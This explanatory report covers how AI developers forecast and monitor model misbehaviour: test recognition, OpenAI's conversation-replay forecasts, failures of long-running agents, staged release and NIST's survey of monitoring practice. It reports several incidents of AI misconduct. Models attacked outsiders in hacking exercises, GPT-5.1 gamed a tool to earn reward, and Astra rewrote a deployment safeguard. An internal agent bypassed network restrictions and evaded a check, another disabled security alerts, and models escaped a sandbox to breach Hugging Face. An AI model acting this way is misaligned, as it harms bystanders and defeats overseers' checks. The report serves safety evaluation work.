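| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Harmful or out of scope |
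| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |

The two models with zeros at the bottom held back for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly thought an attack wouldn't work, so a more capable model with the same priorities might go ahead. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would be wrong, which is the reason one would want. But Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to recognise an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from that. Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs, which puts the upper bound on its rate of attempts at about 1% for exercises like these. That bound doesn't apply to situations Opus 5.5 would take for real work.

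GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. In 89% of runs, it correctly wrote that its tool results were fake. It might have attacked less often if it had believed the outsiders were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the attacks still broke the rules of the task. The 8% for Opus 4.8 could be too low, because most of its runs ended early when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

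So the usual fear may well be justified for the newer Claude models, even though OpenAI found the reverse. The two findings are compatible if a model's behaviour depends on the kind of test it thinks it is in. An agent that suspects a check on its ethics becomes careful. One that suspects a prompt injection test may ignore a genuine warning, and one that sees only a hacking exercise may treat a stranger as a target. An evaluator who knows only that a model recognised the test therefore can't tell whether the score is too high or too low.

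Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. They point out that models sometimes say this in live use too. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic. The recommendation is sensible for judging whether a model would ever do something harmful. Estimating how often it would do so calls for caution, because in OpenAI's comparison all six models behaved better in live use than their test scores implied.

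Good behaviour from a model that has recognised a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in live use, and this problem grows as models improve. OpenAI notes that one generation of models may take an environment for real and the next may easily identify it as artificial. A fixed test can therefore lose its value over time. If a new model scores better than an old one, the developer has to find out whether its behaviour has improved or it has only become better at recognising the test.

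Giving models real tools and real internet access makes a test more convincing, but the July incident showed that it can be dangerous. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. By the start of October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its testing. Developers can make tests realistic without that risk by replaying past conversations with a new model. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that models suspect a test about as rarely in such replays as in live use.

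## Predicting live behaviour by replaying real conversations

A conversation that really took place gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. OpenAI's researchers use such conversations in a method they call deployment simulation. Before releasing a model, they take conversations that people had with an older one, remove the last reply and have the new model write its own. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, published in July 2026, compares the resulting forecasts with the models' behaviour after release. It is probably the most thorough published attempt to make a test resemble live use, and one of the few in which a developer predicted how often its product would misbehave and then measured how often it did.

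### From an old conversation to a forecast

Call the new model X and the one already in use Y. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of messages that users sent to Y. They keep the conversation up to each message and delete everything after it.
2. X writes the next reply, in an environment as close to the live one as the researchers can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to list.
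4. The researchers add anything new to their list, fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. OpenAI can use these rates when it decides whether to release X.
5. If OpenAI releases X, the researchers run the same grading prompts on its live conversations and compare the rates.

For a kind of misbehaviour c, r_c(X) is the share of model X's replies that show c in live use. The forecast of r_c(X) is r_c(X→Y), the share of X's replies that show c when X continues conversations begun with model Y. For example, r_c(5.4→5.2) is a forecast for GPT-5.4 based on conversations with GPT-5.2.

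X writes only one reply per conversation, so the method can't show how users would have responded. The researchers tried simulating several turns, but in early experiments this did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

OpenAI's older safety tests can't give such rates directly. They consist of challenging prompts built around cases that earlier models had handled badly, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with that model. GPT-5.4 broke the harassment policy on 21% of the challenging harassment prompts but in 0.063% of replies in live use, over 300 times less often. The tests show how a model handles hard cases, but a developer who wants to know how many users will see a bad reply has to convert the score somehow.

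### Forecasts for four releases

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hateful content or content that encourages emotional dependence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies.

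For the earlier releases, the researchers made their forecasts after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts in March 2026, before its release, but then made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The model had been live for weeks by then, but nobody on the team looked at the live results until the next day, so the researchers couldn't have adjusted the new forecasts to fit them.

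The simplest use of a forecast is to learn whether a problem will get better or worse. Among the types of disallowed content that the older tests also cover, the rate in live use changed at least 1.5-fold from one release to the next in 13 cases. Replays correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while challenging prompts correctly predicted seven (54%).

That comparison slightly overstates the replays' advantage. Three of the six misses by challenging prompts concerned extremism, where the models had passed every prompt, so the scores were tied and gave no prediction. Without those three cases, replays were right nine times out of ten and challenging prompts seven. Counting a tie as a miss is defensible, since a test that no model fails gives no warning, but it makes the advantage look more certain than ten comparisons can establish. Over all 27 changes, large and small,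 replays got 20 right and challenging prompts got 16.

The researchers also wanted to predict the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error across releases was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, for example, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 in 100,000 are both wrong by that factor.

The replays should be compared with a simpler method, which is to assume that each rate will stay where it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the rates in the paper give a median error of a factor of about 1.5 for both methods, and the simpler one requires no replays.

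The researchers had registered a more formal version of this comparison. If a forecast gives a rate p, and the grader finds K cases in N live replies, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the forecast made the result less surprising. Replays scored better than the no-change assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but slightly worse on average. The test of whether they were better overall gave a p-value of 0.66, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. The forecasts registered before release had done no better, with a p-value of 0.64.

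The average depends heavily on a few common kinds of misbehaviour. Compared with assuming no change from GPT-5.2, the replays did worst on fabricated facts. They predicted 127 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the live rate was 322, closer to GPT-5.2's 268. They beat that assumption by almost as much on lying about tools, where they predicted 198 and the live rate was 207. GPT-5.2's rate had been 65, so assuming no change would have missed a threefold increase in a serious form of dishonesty.

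OpenAI points out that most rates changed little between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes the no-change assumption hard to beat. In eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, replays came closer to the actual rate than that assumption did. This is a fair defence of replays as a warning system, but the comparison selects cases by their outcome. An assumption of no change will do badly where rates changed a lot, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be. A developer who sees a forecast of a large increase has to decide whether it is another case like lying about tools or an error in the replay.

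### The largest miss

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The researchers know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic across these releases. They found calculator hacking when they later audited replays of GPT-5.1, so the method would have exposed it before release.

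For GPT-5.4, the replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2. The replays therefore predicted a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled. In 700,000 conversations, the predicted rate would give about 12 cases and the live rate about 246.

An error like this can arise because the replay environment differs from the live one, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate the two, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations, which gives r(5.4→5.4). The total error then splits into two factors:

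r(5.4) / r(5.4→5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4→5.2)]

Only the environment differs in the first bracket, and only the source of the conversations differs in the second. For calculator hacking, the left side is 35.2 / 1.7, or about 21. The researchers found that, with a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 21 / 2.5, or about 8.

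They suspect the main cause was generating the replays with different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since corrected. This explanation is plausible, because a habit of misusing the browser could easily depend on how the browser is set up.

OpenAI calls this good news because engineers can improve an environment more easily than they can foresee what users will ask. But the split requires GPT-5.4's own live conversations, so nobody could have calculated it before release. Before releasing a new model, a developer can replay the old model on its old conversations and compare the results with its known live rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a check on GPT-5.5, with a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

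For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also switched from comparing a replay with a live rate to comparing replays by GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on the same kind of conversations. If the replay environment halves both models' rates, the ratio between them is still right. The method predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5 on average, with 40% more sexual content and 40% fewer bad replies on mental health. The correction is sensible, but it fails when the environment affects only one of the models. For example, if only the new model has learned to abuse a tool that works differently in the replay, the distortion won't cancel out.

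### Recognising a replay

The replays looked much more like live use to a model than ordinary tests did. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of live conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of replays and at least 98.9% of records from every group of traditional tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py gave many tests away. The live conversations it mislabelled mostly came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

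Metagaming, or reasoning about grading and oversight, was also rare in live use, appearing in 0.12% of conversations. In the traditional tests, its rate ranged from 0.84% to 76%. For this measure and the others, the replay rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the live rate.

This is strong evidence for GPT-5.2 in ordinary chats, where most of a replay is text that a real person wrote. It is harder to make a replay look like live use to an agent, because researchers have to imitate the environment the agent acts on.

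### Replaying an agent's work

An agent such as Codex may use tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or send requests over a network. By the time of the replay, the files and services have changed. The test is meant to find out whether an unreleased model does things like delete data or leak secrets, so giving it access to the real files and services would be dangerous.

OpenAI therefore has another language model invent the tools' responses. To help it, the researchers supplied:

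- the record of the original task, so that the same command gets the same result, including any failures
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can actually run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

The test used about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. A judge model, GPT-5.4, was given a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. When the simulation had no extra help, the judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

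That result depends on how good the judge is. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a similar figure of 47.5%, also with GPT-5.4 as the judge. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated work by GPT-5.6 Sol passed as real 42% of the time, and simulated work by GPT-6 Astra did so 42.6% of the time. The models doing the work had also changed, so the change of judge may not explain the whole drop.

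The best evidence that agent replays can predict live behaviour comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. The replays suggested that it would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of the model. Some of the replayed tasks came from an unfinished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier because the researchers didn't have to rely entirely on what people had asked an older model to do.

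OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 coding tasks, each replayed with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's, meaning behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one of Astra's flagged replays, a user had asked it to deploy an emergency change from unreviewed code. A safeguard blocked the deployment, so Astra rewrote the safeguard to allow an exception.

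The fall from 73 to 34 is too large to be chance, but it may not mean that Astra's behaviour is twice as good. Its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Some of the gap with the original traffic may be because that traffic came from other models that were less prone to such suspicions. OpenAI therefore removed every task in which either model had written that it suspected an evaluation, and Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags. This is reassuring, although the filtering can't remove tasks in which a model recognised the replay but didn't write that it had.

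A second explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that some flags may be missing because the monitor failed to detect Astra's misbehaviour. The monitor judged the replays by the models' written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. To see whether outsiders could use the method, the researchers tried it on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Contributors got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

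The team replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with three of the models. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so an auditor who relied on it would be wrong more than a third of the time.

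In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five models and called the results surprisingly accurate. They were accurate for GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, which appeared in replayed WildChat conversations at a similar rate to live use, although people had written those conversations more than a year before the model existed. Replaying old conversations can therefore reveal a new fault if its cause lies in the model. However, the margin of error has to be about a factor of 11 in either direction to cover 95% of the predictions.

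The errors were larger by a factor of about 37 for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work. WildChat contains little of that work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Companies rarely let outsiders see a model's full reasoning, which also makes prediction harder for them. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Concealed uncertainty is hard to detect without the reasoning that shows the model was uncertain.

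Public data allow comparisons between companies, which can't share their users' chats with each other. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for anything misaligned in the replies. For the 11 models tested with both methods, the ranking almost matched that of Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses invented conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll's cautious reading is that both methods may mostly detect common faults such as made-up facts. They also worried that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same order, but it was o3, also made by OpenAI, so the agreement doesn't rule out favouritism.

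### What the forecasts leave to monitoring

Replays provide little information about rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic of about 2.5 billion messages a day, a fault at that rate would occur about 12,500 times a day. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a million replays have about a 10% chance of including at least one case. Even if a million replays showed no failures, the rule of three would put the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at about three per million.

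An audit needs more than one case to find an unfamiliar fault. The researchers assumed that theirs would detect any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. Their only evidence is that it detected calculator hacking, which was common in GPT-5.1. OpenAI has tested its monitor for coding agents more directly, by removing the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the severe cases as severe, although it rated 95% of them no lower than one level below severe.

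Graders can also make errors that the comparison with live use doesn't reveal, because the researchers use the same grader before and after release. If it wrongly flags one honest reply in 1,000 both times, the predicted and measured rates will both be too high, but the forecast will still look accurate. OpenAI suspects a similar problem with fabricated facts, where removing personal details from the conversations may cause false alarms.

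The replayed conversations cover only part of a model's use. For the ChatGPT study, OpenAI left out business accounts, temporary chats, programs that use the API, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed their data to be used to improve models. Old conversations also can't include what people will ask once a model can do something new. This mattered little in the study because its four models were similar, but the researchers warn against assuming the same after a large change in abilities or tools.

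Simulated tools can also remove the main advantage of replays. In December 2026 OpenAI warned that when these tools respond inconsistently, a model can tell it is being tested even if the task comes from real use. OpenAI therefore has to keep checking that the results still predict live behaviour.

That check is the fifth step, and it requires monitoring, because r_c(X) doesn't exist until X has users. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but by July it had changed its software so much that it could no longer compare them fairly with the live rates. It said it would make this check a priority for later models. A forecast can also become impossible to check for a good reason. If it leads the company to add a safeguard or cancel a release, nobody will observe the rate the original model would have had.

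Even a successful check covers only a short period. For GPT-5.4, the researchers measured live behaviour from day 7 to day 21 after release. When they followed earlier models week by week, the typical misbehaviour rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings during that time, so the models' users were not the only cause. But a developer who stopped measuring after the third week would have missed those changes in the misbehaviour rate.

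## An agent whose failures appeared only in long internal use

In the first half of 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In May the company announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The model also crossed limits that OpenAI had set, and OpenAI had not predicted this from its evaluations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused the model, changed its tests and safeguards, and then let staff use it again.

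### Why short tests say little about long tasks

A long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent has a probability q of breaking a rule at each step, and the steps are independent. The probability that it breaks at least one rule in n steps is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If the agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule at each step, it will break one in only 2% of 20-step tests, so a developer who runs the test 30 times will more likely than not see nothing wrong. On a 500-step task, the same agent will break a rule 39% of the time.

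Real steps are not independent, because mistakes come in bunches. An agent that has misunderstood an instruction will probably violate it repeatedly. Suppose each misunderstanding leads to ten violations, and the average is still one violation per 1,000 steps. A new misunderstanding then begins only once in 10,000 steps, and the share of 500-step runs with any violation is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^500 ≈ 5%

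instead of 39%. A developer who knows only the average failure rate per step therefore can't work out how many long tasks will go wrong.

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the formula that doesn't require independence. Suppose an agent that has broken no rule so far always has a probability of at least ε (epsilon) of breaking one at its next opportunity. Then the probability of a violation within n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. In the example with bunches, ε is 0.01%. But a short test can't establish that such a minimum exists, because the risk might keep falling as the task goes on.

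Some experiments have found that error rates rise as a task goes on, and others that they fall. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total by looking up one number per turn and adding it. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models also became less accurate on each turn as the task went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made them more likely to make new ones. Models that reasoned before answering weren't affected by their earlier mistakes in this way, so the effect may matter less for current agents.

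The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested that agents fail at a constant rate, but he changed his mind in February 2026 after seeing an analysis by Gus Hamilton of how often agents complete tasks of different lengths. Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate falls as a task continues. At the rate of decline Hamilton found, an agent that completes 84% of one-hour tasks would complete about 50% of ten-hour tasks, rather than the 17% implied by a constant rate. The failure rate can fall even if each agent gets more error-prone as it works, because agents may tend to fail the hardest tasks early.

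A test of agents under attack also found less compounding than the simple formula predicts. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran the same scenarios with a limit of four turns and then ten, while an automated attacker tried to provoke unsafe behaviour. The share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. If every turn had carried the same independent risk, the share would have reached 76%. For the category of failures that build up over several steps, the increase was larger, from 62.9% to 80.0%.

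Ord's figures and the running totals measure whether a model gets the work right, not whether it stays within its limits. An agent that gives up at an obstacle fails the task without breaking a rule, while a more persistent one may break a rule to finish. Progress on long tasks could therefore make rule-breaking more common.

### Forgotten rules and harmless-looking steps

Agents are also more likely to overlook an instruction given long ago. Shen and colleagues tested this with 103 tasks such as clearing an inbox, where the user had said early on that the agent must ask before deleting any email. Later the user told the agent to resume the task, sometimes repeating the rule and sometimes not. GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the rule this often:

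| | Rule repeated | Rule only in the earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Short conversation | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long conversation | 1.0% | 12.4% |

The length of the conversation and the missing reminder did harm only in combination. The long conversations were only about 6,000 tokens, far fewer than an agent produces in a day, so the problem could be worse in longer work. It looks fixable, though. When Shen and colleagues added software that repeated the relevant rules and checked each action before it took effect, GPT-5.5 broke none of the rules in 515 runs.

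Agents may stop following some instructions sooner than others. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that as a session grows, models increasingly do things they were told not to do, while still doing what they were told to do. A supervisor who checks only that each report has the required headings could wrongly conclude that the agent is following all its instructions.

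Finally, an agent can cause harm even when each of its steps looks fine on its own. *SafetyDrift* (2026) calls this safety drift and gives the example of an agent that reads an internal document containing passwords and then sends an email. Neither action is wrong by itself, but together they may leak the passwords. Tests and monitors that score one action at a time can't detect this.

### Internal use, a pause and a return

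OpenAI's model combined several of these problems. During one internal evaluation, the company asked it to improve a method for training a small language model and to post the results only on its internal Slack. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on, however, were to submit results on GitHub. The model followed those instructions and, where earlier models had given up, spent an hour getting past the restrictions that should have kept it off the public internet.

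The conflicting instructions make the choice of website partly understandable, but they don't excuse bypassing the restrictions. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When an automated check stopped it, it deliberately evaded the check. Each step could look acceptable, although nobody would have approved the whole sequence. The model said openly what it was doing, both to the user and in its reasoning, so a monitor that read the whole session could easily have caught this. A model that hid its intentions would be much harder to catch.

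After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal access and wrote new evaluations based on them. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer, which kept it within its limits for more of a long session. A new monitor reviews the whole session as it develops. It can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Users can also inspect more of what the model has done.

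OpenAI says that doing better on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. That is encouraging, but evaluations based on past incidents mostly test for known failures. The company restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It didn't say how many sessions this covered, so outsiders can't calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

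### Replaying the failures

Before restoring access, OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying a small set of internal environments in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low-severity.

The result is weak evidence, mainly because OpenAI gives no numbers. If OpenAI had replayed 20 serious failures and the monitor had caught them all, for example, its true miss rate for such failures could still be as high as 14%. OpenAI also knew about the incidents already and had designed the safeguards in response to incidents like them, so the monitor would probably do worse on an unfamiliar failure.

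OpenAI also acknowledges that the model may never attempt the bad action in some replays, because it doesn't always do the same thing twice and engineers can't reconstruct the original environment perfectly. In those cases, a replay without incident is no evidence that the monitor works.

The severity ratings may also understate the risk. In one case the monitor missed, the model issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on the machine. "Low-severity" is a fair description of the damage, but only because the command happened to time out before doing anything.

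### The case for releasing in stages

OpenAI concludes that developers should release a model in stages. If some failures will appear only in real use, they should appear while a few monitored users have access and the developer can still pause the model. The developer can then fix the failure, add a test for it and widen access, much as in a canary release.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research in sandboxes, practical work by employees, and release to outsiders. Each move to the next stage requires a safety review, and the company says it has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time.

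This argument is convincing for faults that are fairly common and reversible. The long-running model's failures appeared in internal use, and OpenAI could fix them before customers had access. But a small group of users can't reveal much about rare failures. If 200 employees each ran one long session a day for 30 days without a serious failure, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3/6,000, or 0.05%, on the failure rate per session. At a million sessions a day after release, that could still mean 500 serious failures daily. OpenAI also notes that internal use reflects its researchers' work, so the findings may not apply elsewhere.

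### When monitoring comes too late

The most serious objection to staged release is that monitoring finds harm only after it has begun. That is tolerable if the company can undo the harm or compensate for it, but monitoring can't justify exposing people to irreversible harm. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one session out of 10,000. The 6,000 internal sessions in the example above would then have a 45% chance of including at least one disaster. It would be better for the company to discover the problem this way than after a public release, but the disaster would still have happened.

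The GitHub submission is a mild example of an action that can't be undone. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, and at least six later record-setting submissions cited it. One came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which had found the method and built on it. The spread of the method did no obvious harm, but closing the page would have been just as ineffective if the agent had published medical records.

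Agents make this worse because they act without waiting for a person. The International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*, warns that this autonomy makes it harder for humans to intervene before failures cause harm.

One reply is that good monitoring can stop a model before the harm occurs. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test left their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later ran its expanded monitoring system on a recording of the activity. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. That would have been plenty of time to stop them. But OpenAI already knew what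 had happened when it ran this replay, as it did with the earlier one. A real case in September is better evidence. Within 15 minutes, the system flagged a model that had reached the internet during training, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, for likely violations of critical security boundaries, OpenAI now expects teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That would have been fast enough for the Hugging Face breach, but too slow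 for an agent that deletes a database in a few seconds, so some actions need approval beforehand.

Stopping an agent at the right moment is also difficult. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models as monitors on 1,139 invented agent runs, each leading towards irreversible harm. The best model, GPT-4o, identified the danger correctly and stopped the run between the first sign of danger and the point of no return in 41% of cases. It stopped too early in 31% and too late in under 1%. The low rate of late stops doesn't show good timing, because a monitor that stopped every run immediately would never be late. Such a monitor would also make the agent useless, so a company would be under pressure to make the monitor less cautious. The models tested are old, and newer ones may judge the timing better.

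### Where limited access stops helping

Another reply to the objection is that restricting access limits the damage. This is right when harm grows with the number of users. If a chatbot gives bad advice, releasing it to 1% of users exposes far fewer people than releasing it to everyone. But the harm that one agent can do with powerful tools and hours to use them depends little on the number of users.

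Internal use can also harm people outside the organisation. Hugging Face was not part of OpenAI's test, and the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted was not part of the AI Security Institute's exercise. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares such incidents to a new aeroplane crashing onto bystanders during a test flight. The people affected didn't agree to take part, and they may not hear about the danger for some time. Transformer reports that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use, but they can file these reports privately, and the law sets no minimum standard for their safety practices.

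In some ways, internal use is riskier than public release. Employees may have versions without the usual safeguards, which a malicious insider could misuse. The models also help write the company's code and monitor later models, so one that quietly altered experiments could affect future systems. Even an innocent mistake can weaken the safeguards that staged release depends on. OpenAI disclosed that one internal agent, told not to send Slack messages, took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

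OpenAI partly accepts the objection in its *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might reach that level in cybersecurity, the company kept its largest planned training run on hold. By November it had concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access.

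It also accepts that some failures are "too consequential to risk appearing in deployment". It looks for these by having other AI agents repeatedly change a model's tasks and surroundings to provoke bad behaviour. This is safer than waiting for an accident, but, as with other tests, the model may recognise that it is being tested. Where a single failure would be unacceptable, a developer therefore needs to restrict what the agent can reach from the start, as well as how many people can use it.

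## How deployed systems are monitored and what gets in the way

Replays, canary releases and staged access all depend on somebody measuring what a system does once people are using it. In 2025 NIST, the US standards institute, asked people who monitor deployed systems what they measure and what makes it hard. Rao and colleagues published the answers in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, and found few methods that practitioners trust.

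### What NIST asked

NIST held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal employees, one for 26 invited outside experts, and one for 157 people from companies, universities and other organisations. Its staff also collected 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the comments and excerpts by subject into six categories of monitoring. The last column of the table gives one possible measurement for each category.

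| Category | Question | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of sepsis cases that an alarm catches |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Share of requests that reach the wrong kind of server |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to users, and are its outputs good? | Share of replies that flatter the user |
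| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Share of simulated attacks that get past the safeguards |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | Share of conversations that break the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people flourish? | Difference in the rate of harmful answers between languages |

A system can do well in one category and badly in another. For example, Claude's misrouted requests still got replies, so a dashboard tracking speed and downtime might have looked normal.

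The workshops are good evidence that practitioners run into certain problems, but they don't reliably show how common or serious those problems are. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 people described themselves as academic researchers, about 42 as deployers or distributors, and about 39 as third-party evaluators, with some choosing more than one role. People who run live systems every day might have listed different problems, and third-party evaluators would gain from more monitoring.

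The papers aren't a fully independent check, because people at the workshops suggested some of them. The search also ended in June 2025, before the faults in Claude and the agent incidents of 2026. Rao and colleagues point out that human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, and suggest that researchers have neglected the subject. That's plausible, but people may simply find it easier to talk about users than about server logs.

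### The obstacles

Many of the complaints were about methods. People at the workshops didn't know what to measure, or whether anyone had assessed the monitoring tools on sale. A measure that suits one use may be useless for another. A hospital can compare a sepsis alarm with later diagnoses, but a company that sells a writing assistant has nothing similar to compare it with. Public databases of AI incidents also use different criteria, so researchers can't simply add up their counts.

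Companies also can't see enough of each other's systems. Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot from a small firm, which built it on a large developer's model. The hospital knows what happened to the patients, the firm has the conversations, and only the developer knows how the model has changed. To trace a bad answer to its cause, someone has to combine the information from all three. But the firm's logs may contain personal data that it can't legally share, and the developer may treat the details of its model as a trade secret. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One person at the workshops called them "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

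Rapid change also makes monitoring harder. Vendors release new features before their customers have decided how to monitor them, and human reviewers can't keep up when the number of users grows quickly.

Incentives to monitor are often weak too. Customers may not want to pay for monitoring, and a company that publishes its failures can look worse than a competitor that doesn't. One person complained that an organisation could take months to approve a field study, so rules meant to protect people can delay finding out whether a system harms them. Monitoring also costs money and needs skilled staff, especially for agents whose tasks run for hours.

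Some of these obstacles will probably shrink. The cost of grading each conversation should fall as models get cheaper and better at it. But companies still won't have access to each other's logs as a result.

### From a log to a grade

Monitoring usually begins with a log. Suppose a shop's chatbot answers questions about refunds. For each reply, the software records the time, the conversation, any tools the chatbot used, and the versions of the model and system prompt. Without the version numbers, engineers might see that the replies got worse on Tuesday but not which change came just before.

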